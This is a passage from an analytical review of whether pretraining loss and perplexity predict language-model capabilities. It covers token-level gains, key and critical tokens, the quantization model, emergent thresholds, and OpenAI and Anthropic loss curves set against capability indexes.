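Gains can also be uneven between two finished models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models whose parameters started training at different sizes. The model with smaller starting values reached a lower loss, mostly through large gains on a minority of tokens. Across ten groups of tokens sorted by difficulty, the gain was largest for fairly hard tokens and smaller for the hardest, which were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict.

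Other results suggest broader gains. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three models with long context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once), repeatedly doubling the length of the text from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, each doubling lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens. But this figure counts every token that improved, however slightly, so 1% of tokens could still account for most of the total gain.

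### Key tokens in long documents

The clearest link between a small group of tokens and task performance comes from research on long documents. Developers often treated low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model could make use of them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had perplexity comparable to that of models with much longer context windows. Nearby text is enough to predict most tokens, so a model can do well on average while ignoring nearly all the earlier text.

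*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first examines which tokens matter on LongEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of numbered entries and has to report the number in one of them. Most tokens in a correct answer repeat the wording of the question, and only the number itself requires the model to find the right line. The loss on the number closely tracked accuracy, while the loss on the other tokens had almost no relation to it.

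Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find its key tokens, their term for tokens that depend on distant text:

1. A strong model predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text (up to 32,000 tokens) and once with only the last 4,096 tokens.
2. A token qualifies only if the longer text lowers its loss by more than 2 nats, which means it becomes at least 7.4 times as probable.
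3. Its loss with the longer text must also be below 2 nats, a probability of at least 13.5%. This removes tokens that are hard to predict however much the model has read.
4. The researchers then average the loss of the model under test over the remaining tokens only.

In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the condition in step 2. Fang and colleagues compared various models' perplexity on these reports with their scores on three long-document benchmarks. A lower perplexity should go with a higher score, so the ideal correlation is −1.

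| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on key tokens | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

On two of the three benchmarks, models with lower ordinary perplexity did slightly worse. But ranking the models by their perplexity on the key tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by their LongBench scores. LongBench consists mainly of realistic tasks such as summarising and answering questions about several documents.

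A correlation across different models can't show that gains on key tokens cause better scores, so Fang and colleagues also trained models with extra weight on tokens that benefit from distant text. After 200 steps of this training, one version of Llama 2 7B scored 46% on LongEval, which tests looking up a number, compared with 24% after ordinary training. On LongBench, which uses more realistic documents, the score rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. Success there presumably depends on more than retrieval.

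Two later studies measured key-token loss as models grew. One of them, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trained seven kinds of small model, most of which combined ordinary attention, which can draw on the whole text, with more efficient methods. Their overall loss curves were nearly identical. Their losses on key tokens differed widely after limited training, but these gaps shrank as training continued. In the models that lagged most, the more efficient method already covered the last 2,048 tokens. That was usually enough to predict the next token, so training put little pressure on the rest of the model to learn to use earlier text.

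In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that the loss on key tokens follows its own scaling law. A formula much like the one for ordinary loss, fitted to smaller models, predicted the key-token loss of larger ones with an average error below 2%. As a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on up to 100 billion tokens of long text, its key-token loss kept falling and its score on RULER generally rose. The benefit persisted after further training for practical tasks, including web search and tool use. So gains on decisive tokens can be gradual and predictable, even when the overall loss barely reflects them. However, the fitted formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a loss below zero.

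These key tokens are specific to long documents. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested two versions of the measure on much shorter texts, comparing different ways of writing out reasoning for Gemma 3 4B. The two versions had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, below the 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. A method that finds the decisive tokens for one ability may therefore not work for another.

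### Critical tokens in reasoning

Reasoning offers a more direct test, because researchers can change one token in a solution and see whether the answer changes. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) defines a critical token as one where the model is uncertain and a mistake will most likely make the final answer wrong. In its arithmetic example, the model was first trained on numbers of up to N digits and then had to handle longer ones. The critical tokens appeared where the model processed the extra digits, and whenever it got a critical token wrong, the final answer was wrong too.

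There are several ways to find such tokens:

- *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from a correct solution, replaces one token with the model's next most likely choices, and lets the model finish each version. A token is critical if none of the reasonable alternatives leads to a correct answer.
- *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser rule. It counts a token as causal if replacing it with the model's second choice turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
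- *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for tokens at which the chance of reaching a correct answer drops sharply.
- *Finding the Cracks* (2026) rewords the question and checks where in the solution the model would now prefer a different token.

These tokens affect whether a solution succeeds. In *Finding the Cracks*, replacing critical tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones. *Cliff Tokens* deleted the token at which the chance of success first collapsed and let the model continue from the text before it. In 18 of the 19 settings that allowed a comparison, this rescued more solutions than going back to the point where an error had become irreversible. The decisive mistake therefore often comes while the solution can still be recovered.

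*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) also applied this idea to training. It ran RL on three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but updated each model only on the 20% of tokens where it was most uncertain about what to write next. The smallest model did as well as it did when trained on all tokens, and the two larger ones did better. The tokens the models were confident about contributed little to their reasoning.

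All of this work studies text that the model writes itself. It shows that an answer's success can depend on a few tokens, but it doesn't test whether pretraining improves predictions of those tokens more than others. It also often measures uncertainty or outcomes instead of the loss on a reference text. Because a model may be uncertain where several continuations would work equally well, *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) compares the success rates of rival next tokens after the same beginning. If they all succeed equally often, the choice between them doesn't affect the chance of success, however uncertain the model is.

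### The quantization model

If gains come in large jumps on particular tokens, we need to explain why the scaling law is smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces called quanta, each of which might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. The model has three hypotheses.

- A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
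- Some skills reduce the loss more than others because more tokens need them. A well-trained network learns the most useful skills first, and a larger network gets further down the same list.
- The frequency with which tokens need each skill follows a power law. The share of tokens that need the skill in place k on the list is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Assume that each token needs exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that token from b to a. A network with the first n skills then has a loss of a on the tokens that need those skills and b on all the others. Adding up the tokens gives

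$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The loss falls in thousands of small steps, which look like a smooth curve because each step is tiny compared with the total. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the size of the network, and the reducible loss shrinks as a power of the number of parameters. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the same reasoning gives a power law for training data, with the exponent α/(α+1).

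The model implies that a small drop in loss can hide a large number of new skills. Take α = 0.35, close to the exponent for parameters in the corrected scaling law. A network with ten times the parameters then has ten times as many skills, but it still has 45% of the smaller network's reducible loss. The skills learned later are numerous, and each affects few tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill matters for one token in a million and saves 2 nats on that token. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.000002 nats, so a drop of 0.03 nats could reflect 15,000 such skills. A skill that is rarely useful in web text may still be common in someone's work. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast new capabilities if they could estimate how often each skill helps predict the training text.

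They first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some came up much more often than others. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. This drop came at smaller network sizes or with less data for common subtasks than for rare ones, and the average loss over all 500 fell along a smooth curve. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, but the researchers built that structure into the task.

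The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from a smaller number of tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. To explain this, the researchers propose that most tokens need several skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning would explain the same pattern more simply, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, because each size had only one training run.

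They also looked for the skills themselves by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouping those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Under the theory, group sizes should fall with a slope of about −1.08 on a logarithmic chart. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. The expected slope came from fitting the average loss itself as a power law. Fits that allow for a loss floor give an exponent of 0.35, which would imply a slope of −1.35, also within the uncertainty.

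*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) reports a much larger test, with more than 100 pretraining runs on real text and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Wang fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token during training and found that the learning on each token mostly happened within a short part of the run. The distribution of these learning times was enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell, whether the runs differed in training time, data or model size. This strongly supports the claim that the smooth curve is the sum of many local steps. It doesn't show that each step is a skill in Michaud and colleagues' sense, or that the skills are useful for anything besides predicting text.

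### Lower loss without better results

Average loss can also fall because of gains on tokens that don't matter for any task. A model might get better at predicting page footers, the order of names in a list or a particular writer's favourite phrases. Since the average treats all tokens alike, a developer who sees only the average can't distinguish these gains from progress on reasoning. For example, loss on the tokens that Lin and colleagues left unselected can fall without the model getting better at mathematics.

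A better model can have a higher loss. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a way of splitting text that lets one token cover several words. An 8-billion-parameter model that used it did better than an ordinary model on a wide range of tasks, although its loss per byte of text was slightly higher. It had fewer tokens with very low losses, partly because the new method merged very common, easily predicted words into longer tokens. It also had fewer tokens with very high losses, so it was badly wrong less often. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they split text differently, but developers can also change the splitting method from one generation to the next.

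In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave two mathematical reasons not to rely on perplexity to choose between models. They began with the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a model can copy a very long string, and one digit of that string is then changed. For a wide class of language models, a small enough change to the input can have only a small effect on the output. If the string is long enough, the model will therefore still output the original string. That copy is wrong, but the loss from the one digit is averaged over the whole string. If the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.1%, for example, the loss of 6.9 nats on that digit would add only 0.0007 nat to the average over 10,000 digits.

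The proof shows that such failures must exist if the model copies the original string confidently at every length, but not how common they are. Veličković and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a small model trained on copying and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. As a string of 0s ending in a single 1 got longer, the models became less likely to copy it correctly, while the string's perplexity approached that of a string of only 0s.

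Their second argument concerns confidence, and it applies even to a single token. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right with a frequency A, and always gives its chosen answer a probability C. Its average loss is

$$\text{loss} = -A\ln C-(1-A)\ln(1-C)$$

This formula can rank models in the wrong order.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 60% | 0.592 |
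| Well calibrated | 75% | 75% | 0.562 |
| Overconfident | 85% | 99% | 0.699 |

The least accurate model has the lowest loss and the most accurate one has the highest. The overconfident model's loss of 4.6 nats on each wrong answer outweighs its higher accuracy. Even a loss measured only on decisive tokens therefore reflects confidence as well as correctness. Fang and colleagues had attributed perplexity's failure to averaging, not to the measure itself. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is a problem but conclude that perplexity is also flawed.

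To see how often this happens in training, they taught a small model to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and saved and tested a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the same length as in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to do better, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and results. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to do worse. The copy that did best on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities.

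So loss was a good guide on familiar inputs but a misleading one on inputs unlike the training data. This supports using loss to compare successive base models on ordinary text, because pretraining penalises overconfidence there. It gives less support for using loss to predict performance on new kinds of task, which is often what people most want to know. The task was artificial and the model small, though, so we can't tell from this study how large the effect is for a frontier model.

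### Measuring where a frontier model's gains fall

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are averages, so they can't show which tokens improved. A developer with two successive base models could find out as follows.

1. Run both models on the same text, which neither saw in training, and record the loss on every token. If the models split text differently, compare the loss on each word or line instead.
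2. Calculate what share of the total drop comes from the most improved 1%, 5% and 20% of tokens, and how much the loss rose elsewhere.
3. Take worked solutions in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Replace tokens one at a time, let a model finish the solution many times, and record how much the success rate falls. The tokens with large falls are decisive.
4. Compare the drop in loss on the decisive tokens with the drop on the rest of the same solutions.

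If decisive tokens make up 1% of the text and account for most of the drop in loss, the gains resemble those in the worked example. If they account for only about 1% of the drop, the view is wrong for that pair of models, at least for those kinds of task. The developer should identify the decisive tokens before looking at where the loss fell, preferably with a third model. Otherwise the developer could easily label whatever improved as decisive.

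Step 3 takes a lot of compute. Testing every token of a 1,000-token solution with 64 continuations each, averaging 500 tokens, means generating 32 million tokens for one solution. Testing a random sample of positions would take less compute, as would using Fang and colleagues' comparison of long and short contexts as a substitute for long documents.

Step 2 can exaggerate how concentrated the gains are. Two equally good models from different training runs would still differ on individual tokens, and sorting by improvement puts chance improvements at the top. Training a frontier model twice to measure this noise would cost too much, but a developer could train several smaller models with the same method and different random seeds, then check how much of the concentration remains after averaging over the runs.

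## The view that falling loss brings new abilities at thresholds

Average loss can't show which tokens a model got better at predicting, but if models gain abilities in a fixed order as their loss falls, it is enough to show how far along that order a model has come. Pachocki defends this view in the post that published OpenAI's losses. He says that OpenAI's models gained new kinds of ability as their loss fell past certain levels, and that a further modest drop should bring more.

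### Compression as the source of capability

Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. This process is simpler and less interpretable than the many techniques, each targeting one ability, that can make AI look like ordinary software. On this account, most of those techniques, such as RL and the software around a model, mainly draw out what pretraining has already produced. To understand how AI advances, one should therefore track how fast developers are getting better at training compressors.

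He also has practical reasons for preferring loss to benchmarks. According to a German summary of the post, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Pachocki thinks that models soon saturate tests of specific tasks, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years and has been a reliable sign of new abilities. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that developers can measure loss before the RL stage, and that a drop can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Pachocki wants developers to use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

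### Why a predictor is also a compressor

The equivalence of prediction and compression is based on a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that relates the length of the best code for a message to the message's probability. A method called arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor whose codes are almost this short. In the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", the three words after "I" have probabilities of 5%, 20% and 1%.

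1. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens, so that each gets a stretch as wide as its probability. "Really" gets a stretch 0.05 wide.
2. The sender keeps only that stretch and divides it the same way for the next token. "Like" gets 20% of it, a width of 0.01, and "chocolate" gets 1% of that, a width of 0.0001.
3. The sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside the final stretch. The ideal length for a width of 0.0001 is 13.3 bits, and 15 whole bits are always enough.
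4. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and checks at each step which stretch contains the number.

The width of the final stretch is the product of the probabilities, so the length of the code is the sum of the token losses plus a bit or two, which doesn't matter in a long text.

The conversion also works in reverse. Any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity gives a probability for each message, 2^−b, where b is the number of bits in the message's code. These probabilities never add up to more than 1. A program that compresses text well is therefore, in effect, a good predictor of it.

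The content of the text connects compression to ability. In a file of 1,000 multiplication problems with eight-digit answers, a compressor that can't multiply needs about 3.3 bits for each digit of the answers, or 3.3 kilobytes in total. A compressor that can multiply needs almost no space for them. Similarly, the right next line of computer code often depends on what the earlier lines do, so a compressor that can work that out saves bits. But a compressor also saves bits by learning how a company's programmers word their comments, and those savings lower the loss in exactly the same way.

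### OpenAI's figures and the abilities Pachocki ties to them

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other losses come from 机器之心. The last two columns convert each loss into the geometric average probability of the correct token and the size of a million tokens after ideal compression.

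| Base model of | Loss (nats) | Average probability | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 179 KB |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 164 KB |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 163 KB |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 163 KB |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 158 KB |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 137 KB |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | 132 KB |

The compressed size fell by about a quarter in four years, with most of the drop coming recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of GPT-5.2 was close to that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Part of this plateau may come from a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the figures may not correct for.

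KIberblick lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with the different levels.

- At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and it became the basis of the first ChatGPT.
- At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models started from there.
- Below 0.8, models made large leaps in cybersecurity and mathematics.
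- At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems.
- Between 0.68 and 0.70, Pachocki expects more abilities that will transform the field. He doesn't know which ones, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

Mathematics is his most striking example. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's Slack. He can imagine a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring work would speed up as much.

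An avalanche like this can happen even if the model improves steadily. Suppose a company has 100 equally hard open problems, makes 1,000 independent attempts at each, and can check every proof automatically. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the company should expect to solve about one problem. If the success rate then rises tenfold with each new model, the expected total goes from about 1 to 10, then 63, then nearly all 100. The success rate rises by the same factor each time, but people outside the company see almost no solutions and then a large number. The jump in solved problems is still real. So the mathematics results fit Pachocki's view, but they fit steady improvement past a strict pass mark just as well.

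The next window starts 0.06 nat below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and ends 0.08 below it. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also 0.08. The unreleased November model's loss is already 0.029 below Astra's, and a further drop of 0.032 would bring a model to the window's upper edge.

### The unknown floor

Whether a drop of 0.03 nat is small depends on how much reducible loss remains, and nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's code. Pachocki concedes this. He also notes that small improvements close to the floor would correspond to large leaps. The share of the reducible loss that a new model removes is

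$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}-\text{floor}}$$

Loss fell by 0.029, from 0.761 to 0.732. If the floor is 0.60, the reducible loss was 0.161 before this step, and the step removed 18% of it. If the floor is 0.70, the reducible loss was only 0.061, and the step removed 48% of it. The table compares this step with the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Its last column applies the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which the reducible loss shrinks as a power of the number of skills a network has learned, again with an exponent of 0.35.

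| Assumed floor | Share removed, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Share removed, GPT-6.2 Astra to November model | Growth in number of skills, GPT-6.2 Astra to November model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16% | 11% | 1.4 times |
| 0.60 | 21% | 18% | 1.8 times |
| 0.65 | 24% | 26% | 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | 26% | 36% | 3.5 times |
| 0.70 | 28% | 48% | 6.3 times |

If the floor is above about 0.63, the latest step removed a larger share of the loss above the floor than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did, even though its raw drop was only about a third as big, and a smaller share if the floor is lower. The floor must be below 0.732, which the November model has reached. If Pachocki is right that models can get to 0.68, the floor is no higher than 0.68 and the latest step removed at most 36% of the loss above it.

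The range is hard to narrow further. Programmers have some freedom in choosing names, comments and the order of lines, and a model that sees more of the surrounding code can predict more of these choices, so the floor depends on how OpenAI runs the test. Even for Chinchilla, where researchers had hundreds of training runs, two fits gave floors 0.12 nat apart, and a gap of 0.10 is enough to turn 18% into 48%. Removing a share of the reducible loss also isn't the same as gaining ability. The last column relies on a theory that is only partly supported in real text, and on an exponent from general text instead of code.

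### Du and colleagues' experiment

The best-controlled evidence for loss thresholds comes from much smaller models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suspected that loss would be a better guide to ability than model size, which had proved a poor one. For example, LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, outperforms GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text.

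To test this, the researchers, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, pretrained more than 30 models with the same architecture, the same tokenizer, and the same four-to-one mix of English and Chinese text. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers then gave the models 12 tests covering six kinds of task in both languages, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and mathematical word problems.

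Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model that had reached the same loss sooner. The shape of the curve depended on the test.

- On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start, with correlations between loss and score of −0.96 to −0.99.
- On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them), models scored no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. After that, scores climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models never got far enough to rise above chance on these four.

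Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference. RACE, one of the eight, is a multiple-choice test with worked examples in the prompt, like MMLU. But its questions are about an article included in the prompt, while MMLU requires knowledge from many subjects.

They also took the losses and scores of four LLaMA models from Meta's published charts. When score was plotted against loss, most points again lay on one curve. The exception was the largest model early in training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of how Meta smoothed its charts. The open Pythia models also fitted the pattern.

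These results led to a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With a threshold η, the score above chance is

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where f(L) rises as the loss L falls. For a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters N as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that a larger model could reach and N₀ and α are constants. The ability therefore appears at the size

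$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This explains why researchers saw thresholds in model size, such as those Wei and colleagues listed, and why the thresholds moved when developers used more or better data. It also implies that if α is about 0.35, an ability whose threshold is half as far above L∞ as another's needs a model about seven times as large.

### Does the threshold survive smooth metrics?

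Du and colleagues knew of the argument that strict scoring creates such patterns, so they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics. One of them, the average probability of the correct option, stayed flat, then began to rise at the same loss as accuracy.

The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options, improved even before the threshold. But a model can lower its Brier score without getting better at picking the right answer. If it puts all its probability on one option at random, it scores 1.5 on average, and if it gives every option 25%, it scores 0.75. A model that becomes less overconfident therefore moves from 1.5 towards 0.75. Before the threshold, the models never scored below 0.75, so Du and colleagues conclude that they were still guessing.

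This is good evidence that the threshold on the exams isn't just a product of all-or-nothing scoring. The evidence for the word problems is weaker, because Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by whether the final answer matched, after a long chain of reasoning, and didn't include it in the smooth-metric check. A strict score on a long answer will stay near zero for a while even if the model is improving at every step.

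The effect Du and colleagues found is also milder than Pachocki's picture, with nothing resembling a wave of new results. Performance is flat until loss falls to 2.2, then starts to improve, and models just past that point are only slightly better than chance. The 2.2 threshold can't be applied to OpenAI's models, because loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nothing guarantees new tipping points at larger scales. They didn't test other optimisers or fundamentally different architectures.

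### Later tests

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with MMLU, published the following year, counts against tying an ability to the average loss. Runs with similar average losses were on opposite sides of a threshold because some had learned the multiple-choice format and others had not. These runs started from partly reset models, though, so ordinary pretraining may behave more predictably. Learning the format also can't fully explain Du and colleagues' threshold, because then RACE, which is also multiple-choice, should have had a flat stretch too.

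In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined how much open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve when their loss stays the same. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, ECI scores rose over time 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or assorted pretraining data.

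If loss fully determined ability, that figure would be zero. Loss did almost fully determine ability in Du and colleagues' models, but those models all had the same training text and architecture, and none had gone through post-training. Ivanov's models differed in all these respects, and roughly half of their progress did not depend on a lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading developers' closed models.

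The theory of Michaud and colleagues raises a different problem. If a network learns its skills in a fixed order, each skill has its own threshold, but with thousands of skills the thresholds lie close together along the whole loss curve. The network would then gain abilities continuously as its loss fell. A level like 0.76 would be special only if many skills that people care about had thresholds near it, or if a task needed several skills and the network learned the last of them there.

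### Thresholds named after the fact

Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after the models had shown those abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The objection matters because it is easy to match each new ability to a value of the loss. The loss fell over the same four years that the list of abilities grew. Sorting the abilities by release date would give the same order as sorting them by loss, and sorting them by spending on RL might too. Telling these explanations apart requires periods in which the loss and the other possible causes did not change together.

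OpenAI's models improved a great deal from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although their loss barely changed. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

Pachocki's explanation is that GPT-4 had already acquired the crucial ability, usable chain-of-thought, when its loss reached 0.91, and that OpenAI then spent years learning to exploit it. This is plausible, but if every gain at a constant loss counts as better use of an old ability, and every gain at a lower loss counts as a new ability, hardly any result could contradict the theory.

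He concedes that perplexity has other weaknesses. Chain-of-thought makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so perplexity doesn't reflect the technique behind much of the progress of the past two years. Perplexity also doesn't show what a model can do on any specific task, and it helps predict abilities only for someone who already believes that lower perplexity brings them. And since each developer measures loss on its own data, OpenAI's levels can't be applied directly to models from Anthropic or Google.

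OpenAI's test set also contains only code, and Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. A model trained on more code could get closer to 0.70 without improving as much at anything else. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better training recipes.

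The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is the only one of Pachocki's thresholds that he named in advance, and he didn't specify which ability he expects there. Almost any impressive result from a model in that range could therefore count as a success. Before reaching that range, OpenAI could make the forecast much more specific by publishing a list of tasks that its current models fail, with the loss at which it expects each to become possible. It would also have to give an older base model the same post-training as the new one. Otherwise, the new model might solve a task because of different post-training rather than lower loss.

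## The view that post-training matters more than loss

A new model may solve a task that an older one failed only because its developer has got better at post-training. This point is central to Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, because loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss usually implies a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. On this view, a base model with a given loss should reach at least a certain level of ability with competent post-training, and better post-training may take it much further.

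### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan's evidence comes from two sets of three models. 机器之心 reports their losses and AECI scores from his charts, and Epoch AI gives ECI scores for the same models. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Released | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
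| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 nat and the ECI score rose by 18 points. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08 nat, roughly forty times as much, but the ECI score rose by only 8 to 13 points, depending on the version of GPT-3.5. Under the index's formula, a model with GPT-4o's ECI score should get about 3% on ARC-AGI, and one with o3's score about 59%.

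The two indexes agree closely on these models, so Anthropic's private tests can't account for the gaps. The agreement is only a partly independent check, because the AECI relies heavily on Epoch AI's public data. But the 90% intervals for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the public index don't overlap.

Reasoning accounts for much of the gain in the Claude models, but not all of it. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 2.9 AECI points over its predecessor without extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, gained another 7.6. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 tokens for thinking, so its score partly reflects extra computation at the time of answering, which Claude 3.6 Sonnet did not have.

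Other pairs of models on OpenAI's curve also have similar losses but different capability scores. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier, yet they are 21 points apart on the ECI. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whose losses are also close, are 27 points apart. GPT-4.5 even scored 12 AECI points below o3, despite having a lower loss.

### Anthropic's loss and AECI series

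The article also contains Anthropic's own loss curve, starting with the first Claude model. The table combines this curve with the AECI scores that 机器之心 reports, which cover ten of the 13 models.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
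| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
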